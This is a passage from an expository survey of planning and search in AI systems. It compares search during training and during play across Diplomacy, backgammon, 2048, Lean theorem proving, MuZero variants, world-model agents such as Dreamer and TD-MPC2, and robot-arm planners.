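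*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) found the opposite in Atari games. It also used recorded games, but its program performed best when it used search during both training and play. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so recordings can cover most of what a player might do. Besides its larger action set, StarCraft II has hidden units and an opponent, so the contrast doesn't prove that the size of the action set caused the collapse.

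### Sets of orders in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. A player has up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, and an action is a complete set of orders, one per unit. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn. All players reveal their orders simultaneously, so a player who always chose the same orders in the same position would be easy to beat. Standard MCTS is unsound here because it assumes that players move one at a time. The programs below play "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk to each other.

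Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a policy network on about 46,000 human games and added a search that looks one turn ahead. Their program, SearchBot, usually takes each player's most probable sets of orders, five per unit, so a player with ten units gets 50 candidates. It then uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium among these candidates. In each round, every player draws a candidate, checks how well the alternatives would have done against the other players' draws, and gives more probability to those that would have done better. To score a combination of candidates, the program plays on for two or three turns with the policy network, then applies a value estimate.

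With 50 candidate actions for each of seven players, there are about 780 billion combinations, but a round of regret matching evaluates only about 350 of them. Even so, SearchBot took between 2 and 20 minutes per turn. Regret matching is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in special cases, such as two-player games with strictly opposed interests, so the evidence that it works with seven players came from experiments.

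SearchBot scored 52.7 percent against six copies of its own policy network, where an equally strong player would score 14.3 percent. Considering just two candidate actions per player was enough for a large gain. The top two finishers of the 2017 world championship also played 35 games against six copies of each program, scoring 22.5 percent against the policy network and 5.7 percent against SearchBot. Search therefore helped a lot even though the program could consider only a tiny fraction of the actions.

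A planner that considers only a fraction of the possible actions needs that fraction to include the right ones. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) show a position that is strong for France unless Austria finds one of two sets of orders. A random set has about a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them. Their program DORA, which learned without human games, therefore adds new candidates to those its network proposes. It finds an equilibrium among the existing candidates, randomly changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and adds the variant that does best against that equilibrium. Using this step in training raised DORA's rating from 927 to 1,023. When the new candidates were completely random sets of orders, the rating reached only 956.

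In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 87 percent in 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, it scored 11 percent against six copies of SearchBot, below the 14 percent that equally strong players would average, although a single SearchBot scored 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA. Both versions use the same map and orders, but players in the seven-player game must cooperate to make progress, and DORA had learned conventions that the other players didn't follow.

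A later program, Diplodocus, used a search with a penalty for straying too far from human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament in which two versions of the program played with 62 humans. The two versions had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

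### Text and formal proofs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a failed attempt to train such a model the way AlphaZero learned chess. The researchers split answers into smaller parts and used MCTS, guided by a value model, to find answers to training questions. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

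DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. The first is that the search space is exponentially larger than in chess. The researchers limited how many continuations each node could have, but this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its reconstruction of the project. The second is that every step of the search depends on a value model that can judge unfinished answers, which is hard to train. With a value model trained beforehand, search could still improve answers when the model is in use. Similarly, in StarCraft II, search helped during play but broke the training loop.

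The report gives no measurements for the attempt, and one team's failure doesn't show that the method can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later added tree search to this kind of training, using steps of 256 tokens, which limits the tree to about 64 steps. Longer steps made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find correct solutions.

Actions are just as hard to list in proof search using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The search program starts with a goal, the statement to prove, and applies commands called tactics. A tactic may close the goal, replace it with simpler goals or fail with an error. The number of possible tactics is unlimited because a tactic can contain any formula.

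Google DeepMind's AlphaProof nevertheless uses a tree search modeled on AlphaZero's. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its network first learned to imitate steps from human proofs and then improved by trial and error. The tree needs one change. If a tactic splits a goal into two, the program must prove both, whereas any one successful tactic is enough to prove a single goal. Chess trees alternate in the same way between a player's own moves and the opponent's replies. On hard problems, AlphaProof also continues training on the problem itself before it answers. (Thomas Hubert is the first author of the papers on both Sampled MuZero and AlphaProof, and *NanoProof* (2026), an open-source Lean prover, cites both.)

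*Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar prover, which samples tactics from a language model and adds more candidates at a node as the search returns to it. The same model also estimates values. This search can prove many Olympiad-level problems on its own, and for larger tasks it is one part of a system that also reasons informally. DeepSeek itself had success with tree search in Lean with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which uses a variant of MCTS with extra rewards for exploring new proof paths. *Prover Agent* (2025) lists it alongside three provers that use best-first search, a simpler method that always extends the most promising line.

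Recent provers use tree search and other approaches. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes combining a learned tactic policy with a search that backtracks after failures. It also covers APOLLO, which starts from a complete proof, uses Lean's error messages to find the parts that fail, and repairs them.

Tree search worked in Lean and failed in DeepSeek's training, but neither action set can be listed, so size alone can't explain the difference. Hidden states and chance can't explain it either, because the state of an unfinished answer is the text so far, and adding a given token always produces the same new text. DeepSeek's training also had a clear signal of success, because fixed rules checked the final answers.

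The main difference is the feedback the program gets at intermediate steps. Lean immediately rejects an invalid step and shows exactly which goals remain after a valid one. In ordinary text, a false step looks much like a true one, and bad reasoning may still lead to a correct final answer, so it is much harder to train a value estimate for intermediate positions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks and amounts of computation. A controlled test would run the same model and search on the same problems, once in prose and once in Lean.

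## Experiments with dice and other chance events

Expectimax adds an average over the possible rolls to the maxima and minima of minimax. Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, writes it for a game with a single player as two formulas that call each other. Suppose an action in state $s$ earns a reward $r$ and leads to a position $s'$, after which a chance event produces the next state $s''$. With $p$ plies left to search,

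$$V_{\max}(s,p) = \max_a \big[\, r + V_{\text{chance}}(s',\,p-1) \,\big], \qquad V_{\text{chance}}(s',p) = \sum_{s''} \Pr(s'' \mid s')\, V_{\max}(s'',p).$$

When $p$ reaches 0, the program uses its value estimate of $s'$ instead of the sum. The position $s'$ is an afterstate, which in backgammon is the board after one player has moved and before the other has rolled.

### Pruning at chance nodes

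Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and a program has already evaluated move A at 0.2. Move B leads to four equally likely rolls, and the opponent has 20 replies to each. With the opponent's best replies, the first two rolls are worth −0.5 and −0.6 to the program.

Because the roll is random, the first value isn't enough to reject B, as it would be if the opponent could choose the roll. If the other three rolls were worth 1 each, B would average 0.625. After the second roll, the average could still reach 0.225. The program then looks at the third roll and finds a reply that limits its value to 0.1. Now B cannot average more than 0, so the program skips the other 19 replies to that roll and all 20 to the fourth, having examined 41 of the 80 positions.

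This method is Star1, one of two that Bruce Ballard devised. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, it requires knowing the highest and lowest possible values. Star2, the other, first examines one reply to each roll. The opponent may have a better one, so the result is an upper limit on the roll's value to the program. If the four limits are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, B cannot average more than 0, and the program rejects B after examining only 4 positions. If the program picks poor replies, however, the limits are too high to reject anything, and the program has to search the rolls properly.

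Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer, in *\*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon*, found that Star2 considerably outperformed plain expectimax. It let strong programs search every line to depth 5 under tournament conditions, up from 3. But they found the extra depth hardly necessary, because programs with modern evaluation functions could move their pieces well without deep searches.

### Backgammon

Berliner (1977) had already argued, in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, that backgammon's wide game tree forces a program to rely on knowledge instead of search. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed at IBM, acquired that knowledge by playing against itself. At 1-ply, it evaluates the position after each of its legal moves and picks the move that leads to the best one. At 2-ply, it also considers the opponent's possible rolls and replies.

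In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) compared TD-Gammon's play at 1-ply and 2-ply on about 800 test positions. They measured how many points a player loses per decision by not choosing the best move, where an ordinary win is worth 1 point and the largest win is worth 3. TD-Gammon lost 0.0120 points at 1-ply and 0.0084 at 2-ply, so the second ply removed about 30 percent of the error. They estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points.

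Their main experiment used rollouts, which Galperin (1994) had earlier presented as a way to improve a player's decisions during the game. For each candidate move, the program plays the game to the end many times with random dice, using the same base player to choose moves for both sides. It then plays the candidate with the best average result. The values of candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, so the program needs 10,000 or more games per candidate. Even after it drops moves that are clearly worse or practically equal, choosing one move takes about a million decisions by the base player.

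Full rollouts were too slow with large networks, so the program stopped each one after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's value estimate of the position it had reached.

| Base player | Points lost per decision | With rollouts | Error divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Simple network | 0.0400 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
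| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 |
| Small self-taught network, 11-step rollouts | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon, 7-step rollouts | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 |

Full games confirmed that rollouts made the simple network about as good as TD-Gammon at 1-ply. It lost to TD-Gammon by 0.52 points per game without rollouts but by only 0.01 with them, which is within the margin of error. The last row is less reliable because the test's correct answers came from TD-Gammon's own rollouts. The program in that row took 65 seconds per move on 32 processors of a supercomputer. A quicker version took 18 seconds per move and lost 0.0027 points per decision, still about half the estimated loss for the best humans.

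Dice add very little computation to a rollout, because each rollout follows a single sequence of rolls. A full seven-ply search would evaluate about $10^{17}$ positions, with 20 moves at the first ply and 420 branches at each of the other six. Running 10,000 seven-step rollouts for each of 20 candidate moves takes only 1.4 million decisions by the base player. However, rollouts measure how good a move is if both sides then play like the base player. Rollouts with random play are therefore a poor guide to a move's value under good play, and the table shows how much error remains when the base player is weak.

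TD-Gammon's success at one or two plies therefore depended on its value estimate. Dice may also reduce the effect of errors in such estimates, since averaging over the 21 distinct rolls cancels some of the individual errors, though not an error that affects all the positions equally.

### 2048

The puzzle 2048 has chance events but no opponent. The player slides all the tiles on a 4×4 board in one of four directions. When two equal tiles collide, they merge into one tile of twice the value, and that value is added to the score. A new tile then appears on a random empty square, with a 90% chance of being a 2 and a 10% chance of being a 4. The game ends when the player cannot move.

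Guei trained a value estimate on 200 million games and combined it with expectimax search at different depths. The estimate comes from large lookup tables of tile patterns, and the search uses the exact rules of the game.

| Plies searched | Average score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412,785 | 2,208 |
| 2 | 518,027 | 5,622 |
| 3 | 563,316 | 5,650 |
| 4 | 571,386 | 27,809 |
| 5 | 608,679 | 42,177 |
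| 6 | 625,377 | 40,936 |

The second ply raised the score by 25 percent and the third by another 9 percent. Beyond three plies, the gains are too uncertain to show whether each added ply helped, partly because Guei tested the deepest search on only 100 games. Still, reducing the search from six plies to one lowered the score by about 213,000 points, while removing any of the program's other techniques lowered it by at most 51,000.

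### Stochastic MuZero

MuZero's learned model of a game predicts only one next state for each action. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, a 2022 paper by Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced Stochastic MuZero, a version that can represent chance by splitting each step in two. The current state and the action determine an afterstate, and a chance event leads from there to the next state.

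The search tree alternates between decision nodes, which represent states, and chance nodes, which represent afterstates. At a decision node, the program chooses an action with nearly the same rule as AlphaZero. At a chance node, it draws an outcome at random according to the predicted probabilities. Each simulation follows one outcome per chance node, as a rollout does, and likely outcomes get more simulations.

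The program has to learn what the chance events are. During training, an encoder network takes what happened next as input and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes, 32 in DeepMind's *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022). Another network receives only the afterstate and learns to predict how likely each code is. In a blog post about the paper, Julian Schrittwieser (2022) reports that the model ended up using 21 codes in backgammon, one for each distinct roll of two dice, and only one in Go, which has no chance events.

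Stochastic MuZero scored about 510,000 in the game 2048, according to Guei. HyperAI's benchmark table *2048 On 2048* gives the original paper's rounded scores as 300,000 for ordinary MuZero and 500,000 for an AlphaZero that searched with the true rules. Having to learn the rules therefore made little or no difference to the score, but MuZero's inability to represent chance lowered it by about two fifths. MuZero replans after every tile, so replanning alone did not make up for the missing probabilities.

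The paper describes the 2048 result as matching or exceeding the state of the art, but whether it does depends on how long the other programs are allowed to search. Guei lists an earlier program by Wojciech Jaśkowski that averaged 609,104 points with one second per move.

In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero grew stronger with more simulations and overtook the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a leading open-source program. That setting searches three plies, which takes several million positions per move. Stochastic MuZero searched far fewer; the pseudocode sets 1,600 simulations per move for its training games. The two programs also use different networks, so the search method may not account for all of Stochastic MuZero's advantage. In Go, which has no randomness, it played as well as ordinary MuZero, so the added components for modeling chance did not weaken its play.

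In a related experiment, *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair and colleagues, 2021) treated the opponent's moves in chess as random events in the environment and had the program learn codes for them. The program clearly outperformed a MuZero trained on the same kind of recorded data. Since the rules of chess had not changed, the difference came from what the model could represent. Researchers have since combined Stochastic MuZero's tree with the Gumbel method for small numbers of simulations. They have done this in 2048 and, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), in other puzzles.

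### FF-Replan

In 2004, a planner that ignored probabilities altogether won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition. The organisers gave each program a description of a small world, such as a robot arm stacking blocks, and let it try to reach a goal 30 times within 15 minutes. Most entrants treated the task as an MDP and took the probabilities into account. The winner, FF-Replan, worked as follows, according to Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*:

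1. Keep only the most likely outcome of each action and delete the others.
2. Give the resulting problem, which contains no chance, to FF, a fast planner for such problems.
3. Follow FF's plan until something unexpected happens, then make a new plan from there.

A later version turned each possible outcome of an action into a separate action, so the planner planned as if it could choose which outcome occurred. This version was not entered in the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and his co-authors ran it on the same problems, it beat the official winner in eight of the nine domains.

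FF-Replan did best on problems where accidents were easy to fix. If the arm drops a block, it can pick the block up again, so planning for the drop in advance gains almost nothing. The 2004 version did badly on problems with dead ends, such as blocks that may explode, but planners that reasoned about probabilities failed there as well. Only the later version of FF-Replan had any success on the exploding blocks. The exploding-block problems of 2006 were easier, and FF-Replan seems to have been lucky on a driving problem with flat tyres. The competitions show that ignoring chance could save more computing than it added on those problems, but they are weak evidence about problems where accidents matter.

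### When chance matters

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) called a problem probabilistically interesting if removing chance from it puts a planner at a disadvantage. According to the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it takes. It must also have a dead end, and a point where two choices could both still lead to the goal but one makes the dead end less likely.

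Thiébaux and Little's simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, in which case someone will certainly put the ladder back, or climb down without it. In their problem file, climbing down without the ladder has a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. FF-Replan's first version ignores the fall because it is the less likely outcome, and then selects climbing because that plan takes one step instead of two. The later version also selects climbing, because it treats the safe descent as an outcome it can choose. With either version, the person dies 40 percent of the time, and replanning cannot help after a fatal fall.

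A planner can avoid this mistake by giving each outcome a cost of $-\ln(\text{probability})$. A safe descent without the ladder then has a cost of 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of 0. But this method finds only the single most probable path. Suppose one action reaches the goal with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise kills the agent, while another always reaches the goal by one of two equally likely routes. The planner picks the first action because each route of the second has a probability of only 0.5.

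2048 poses the same problem as the roof example. The game ends when the board is full and no tiles can merge. Careful moves postpone this, which probably explains much of MuZero's poor score. Randomness alone can badly hurt a planner that ignores it when the agent can avoid accidents but cannot undo them.

When a planner does model chance, the main effect is that it cannot look as far ahead, but in backgammon this matters less than the size of the tree suggests. Any particular roll of two different numbers has a probability of 1 in 18, so a line of play that depends on three such rolls comes up once in 5,832 games. Such a line barely affects the average result, whereas a forced checkmate at the same depth decides a chess game. Good value estimates can therefore replace most of the deep search.

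Sampling is less reliable when a rare outcome is catastrophic. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, a planner that samples 100 outcomes will miss the disaster about nine times out of ten. Backgammon and 2048 barely test this, because each chance event has few possible outcomes with fixed probabilities, and no roll or tile is both very rare and ruinous. They also don't test planning when the outcome of a chance event stays hidden, as with cards dealt face down.

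## Experiments where the rules must be learned

Millidge writes in a post for Conjecture that direct optimisation succeeds in "narrow and known domains", and most of the planners described so far searched with exact rules. When nobody can write the rules down, a program can learn a simulator, often called a world model, from experience. A planner can search with it in the same way, but every predicted step may be slightly wrong.

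### Compounding error and model exploitation

Suppose a model predicts where a moving object will be one step later, and is never off by more than 1 cm. To look two steps ahead, it has to start from its own first prediction. The second prediction then adds up to 1 cm of new error to whatever has become of the old one. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the resulting limit. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$, and one step of the real system multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, then the error after $k$ steps is at most

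$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^i.$$

The table applies this to the object, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 cm.

| How the system treats small differences | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them ($L = 0.8$) | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Preserves them ($L = 1$) | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Enlarges them ($L = 1.2$) | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes in the same direction. But the pattern fits experiments on simulated and real machines. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) found that large prediction errors correlate most strongly with unstable dynamics, where small differences grow. A planner can limit the accumulated error by carrying out only the first action of each plan and then planning again from a new observation, which resets the error to zero.

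A second problem, which researchers call model exploitation, remains even with replanning. The plan with the highest predicted value may be one that the model overrates, as with the overestimated actions in StarCraft II. Suppose one plan is worth 20 points and the model values it correctly. The others are worth 0, but the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. With nine worthless plans to compare, the planner picks one of them about 19 percent of the time. With 999, it almost always does. More search therefore makes the decision worse in this example, even though the model is the same. In chess, the exact rules prevent errors in predicting the next position, but errors in the value estimates at the end of each line can still cause the same problem.

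*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedies for errors in a learned model. A program can keep its rollouts short, or it can train several models and rely less on predictions where they differ, because a difference suggests a situation outside the training data.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) addressed exploitation in a model that represents scenes as latent states, which are lists of numbers computed by a neural network. A plan could end in a latent state close to the goal's even though the scene it represented did not match the goal. Pham and Bera added a second check that translates the predicted end state back into a description of the scene. Average success over four control tasks rose from 77.5 to 94.8 percent. The new program also used a different search method and a learned starting plan, so the check may not account for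 the whole gain.

### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took a different approach to model error. Their program, MuZero, doesn't try to predict what the board or screen will look like. It predicts only the three quantities that its search needs, using three functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state $s^0$.
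- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state: $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function returns move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: $(\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$.

In training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position and feeds in the next five actions that the player really took. At each step it compares its predictions with the record. The quantity it minimises is

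$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) \Big],$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $u$ is the reward received, $z$ is the final result or a later estimate of it, $\pi$ gives the shares of visits from the search, and each $\ell$ measures a prediction error. Nothing requires a hidden state to resemble a position, as long as it leads to the right predictions.

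MuZero uses AlphaZero's search, with the dynamics function in place of the rules. It is given the legal moves in the actual position, but not in positions deeper in the tree. It also has no signal that an imagined game has ended, so the search can continue past checkmate, and the network has to learn that the value no longer changes after that point.

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also played all 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark, with 50 simulations per search. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100, its median score was 2,041. The best earlier program, R2D2, used no search and had a median of 1,921. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games with about half as much practice. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited practice to 200 million frames per game, a version that repeated its search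 on old positions scored 731, against 431 for the best earlier program under the same limit.

Extra search during play helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet its strength kept rising with searches of up to 10 seconds, as AlphaZero's did with the true rules. In Atari, the average score rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at about 100 simulations and then fell a little. The policy network also played Atari well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

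MuZero's Go result shows that a planner can succeed without anyone giving it the rules. But Go's rules are fixed and involve no chance, and MuZero had a huge amount of practice, with 1,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games.

### Search in training and search at play

A fully trained MuZero that plays well without search may still have needed search during training to become skilled. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) separated the effect of search during training from its effect afterward in eight tasks. Three were the video games Ms. Pac-Man, Hero and Minipacman, a small Pac-Man clone. Three involved controlling simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a standing humanoid, and Acrobot, a double pendulum that the program must swing upright. The other two were 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong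 push can be impossible to undo.

MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search supplies the move probabilities that the network learns to imitate, and it chooses the moves that generate new data. During evaluation, it chooses the program's moves. The researchers switched these uses on and off. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100. None of the three versions shown used search during evaluation.

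| Task | Search only for learning targets | Search only to generate data | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

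A version that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search at play had a median of 46.7. Search during training therefore accounts for about 44 points and search at play for about 10. The effect of search at play varied widely across tasks. It raised the share of Go games won against a strong amateur-level program from 40 to 72 percent and tripled the score in Acrobot, but it made no difference in Hero and very little in Minipacman.

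For most of these tasks, then, the learned policy does nearly as well alone as it does with search. This partly fits Millidge's claim, but it doesn't show that planning was useless, because the policy learned from a planner.

Shallow search was often enough for training. Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the tree during training and then tested the policy without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and a tree two steps deep produced a reasonably good policy even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still improved performance in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but worsened it in Minipacman. These results apply to training a policy and don't show that a chess program could search only two plies when choosing a move.

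They also gave trained programs up to 625 simulations per move. This helped slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, but the median score across tasks fell 4.7 points below the normal search, perhaps because errors accumulated in longer rollouts. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median only about 2 points above the normal search. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but the simulator gave the search access to hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

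Model error was therefore not the main limit on performance in most of these tasks. Breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy, performed very badly even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations were enough to try each of the five actions once, and picking the one with the highest value estimate was much worse than following the policy. As in StarCraft II, the likely reason is that value estimates are unreliable for actions that the policy rarely chose.

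Search did not make up for a program's unfamiliarity with a maze either. The researchers trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the true simulator did better, but its scores were still well below those of a program trained directly on the new mazes.

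The study is limited because most of its tasks had little or no chance or hidden information, and the researchers suspect that many of them don't require sophisticated reasoning. It also doesn't give a simple rule for predicting where search during play will help, since the two tasks in which it helped most, Acrobot and Go, are very different.

### Plans unlike the training data

A planner improves on its policy by finding actions the policy would not have chosen, but its model has learned mostly from what that policy did. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how serious this conflict is, using 80 MuZero programs trained on three tasks with no randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout.

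The first test compared the model's predicted rewards for a series of actions with the actual rewards. Even for actions MuZero itself chose, the error grew steadily with the number of steps. The second test covered every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps for the cart and four for the other tasks. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same programs learned later. If a model's evaluations do not show that a policy is better, a longer search with that model will not lead to it.

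Next they removed the policy's guidance from the search, so that all actions started equal, and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model to test the model by itself. This free search worked to some extent for the cart but failed completely in the other two tasks. With the policy's guidance restored, searching the learned model beat the policy alone for the cart and the spacecraft, though by much less than searching the true simulator could. It didn't beat the policy in Breakout.

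In chess, the policy in MuZero's selection rule saves time by steering the search towards promising moves. With a learned model, the policy therefore also keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict. This limits the search to small changes from what the program already does.

These were small programs, and random rollouts are a severe handicap. When MuZero used its value network, it played substantially better with search than without it in all three tasks. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that learning a model helps MuZero mainly by improving the internal representations behind its policy and value estimates. This explanation is hard to reconcile with full-size Go, where the program kept getting stronger as search increased a hundredfold.

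### Training a policy inside a learned world

Since search during training often matters more than search during play, a program might use its model only for training, as the Dreamer programs do. They learn a world model from experience and train a policy on imagined rollouts from that model. During play, the policy picks each action directly, so planning adds no time to a decision.

Their best-known test is Minecraft, a video game set in a new, practically endless world each time. The task is to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to do so from scratch without human examples. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that its successor, Dreamer 4, was the first program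 to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, without playing the game during training. Dreamer 4 used a model with 2 billion parameters and did better than programs that only imitated the recordings.

Minecraft has long horizons and a vast number of states, and the player sees only part of the world. Millidge lists or implies all three as difficulties for direct planning. The Dreamer results show that amortised planning can cope with them, but they don't show that search during play would fail, because neither result comes from comparing the two methods.

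### TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, kept the search at play. Their program controls simulated bodies whose actions are continuous, with up to 39 control signals. Like MuZero, it learns a latent model that predicts rewards and values without reconstructing what it sees. It then chooses an action as follows:

1. Draw many sequences of $H$ actions at random from a bell curve for each control signal, and add some from the learned policy.
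2. Run each sequence through the model and score it by $\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r_h + \gamma^H q_H$, where $r_h$ is a predicted reward and $q_H$ is the value estimate at the end.
3. Move the bell curves towards the sequences with the best scores, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Carry out the first action, observe the result and plan again, starting from the remainder of the old plan.

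The value estimate allows a short horizon, which leaves little time for errors to compound. The original TD-MPC planned five steps ahead and used six planning rounds by default.

TD-MPC2 used the same settings for all 104 tasks and outperformed DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method in all four task groups. Its lead was large on difficult tasks, such as making a simulated dog run. In a smaller test with camera images, it performed about as well as the best alternatives. A version with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks at once and averaged 70.6 out of 100, compared with 16.0 for a version with 1 million. However, Hansen and colleagues note that DreamerV3 had produced strong results in games with discrete actions, such as Minecraft, and that nobody had yet extended TD-MPC2 to such games.

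Switching off a program's search shows how much the search contributes, which comparing whole programs can't isolate. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) shows that TD-MPC2's policy network performs worse than its planner. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), the paper on the original TD-MPC, found that this gap tends to be larger when there are more control signals, as with a four-legged body. In these experiments, planning added most with continuous actions, which Millidge listed as a difficulty. One likely reason is that a policy network makes more errors when it must set many signals in a single pass, and a short search can correct them.

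### Robots

Mistakes are more serious on a physical robot, and the planner has to choose actions quickly. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which adds a model of a robot arm's actions to a network that had learned from internet video. Meta trained the action model on less than 62 hours of recordings. The program plans by searching for the action whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

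The researchers compared it with Octo, a learned policy that doesn't search, on robot arms in two laboratories where neither program had trained. Each figure is the average of the results from the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
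| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The planner clearly did better, although the two programs also differ in their networks and training data. People also helped it pick up and place an object by supplying pictures of two intermediate goals. The program switched between goals on a fixed schedule, so it never planned more than one action ahead. The researchers give the two familiar reasons why longer plans are hard: prediction errors accumulate, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. They also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because the training data contained few larger ones.

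The program took 16 seconds on one graphics card to plan each action, testing 8,000 candidates. That is 500 predictions a second, compared with the 80,000 positions a second that AlphaZero examined. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions therefore needs almost five minutes of planning. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, planning took four minutes per action for only 800 candidates, or 72 minutes per attempt, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place.

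Newer programs are faster, but their planning times still range from about a second to minutes.

| Program | Planning time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | One action, one step ahead |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 16 seconds | One action, one step ahead |
| Ctrl-World | 29 seconds | Predictions 15 steps ahead, batch of 4 |
| WEAVER | 1.65 seconds | A complete decision, 15 steps ahead, batch of 4 |
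| World Action Planner | 30 seconds | A broad search at the start of a sub-task |
| World Action Planner | 2 to 3 minutes | A local search for a better plan |

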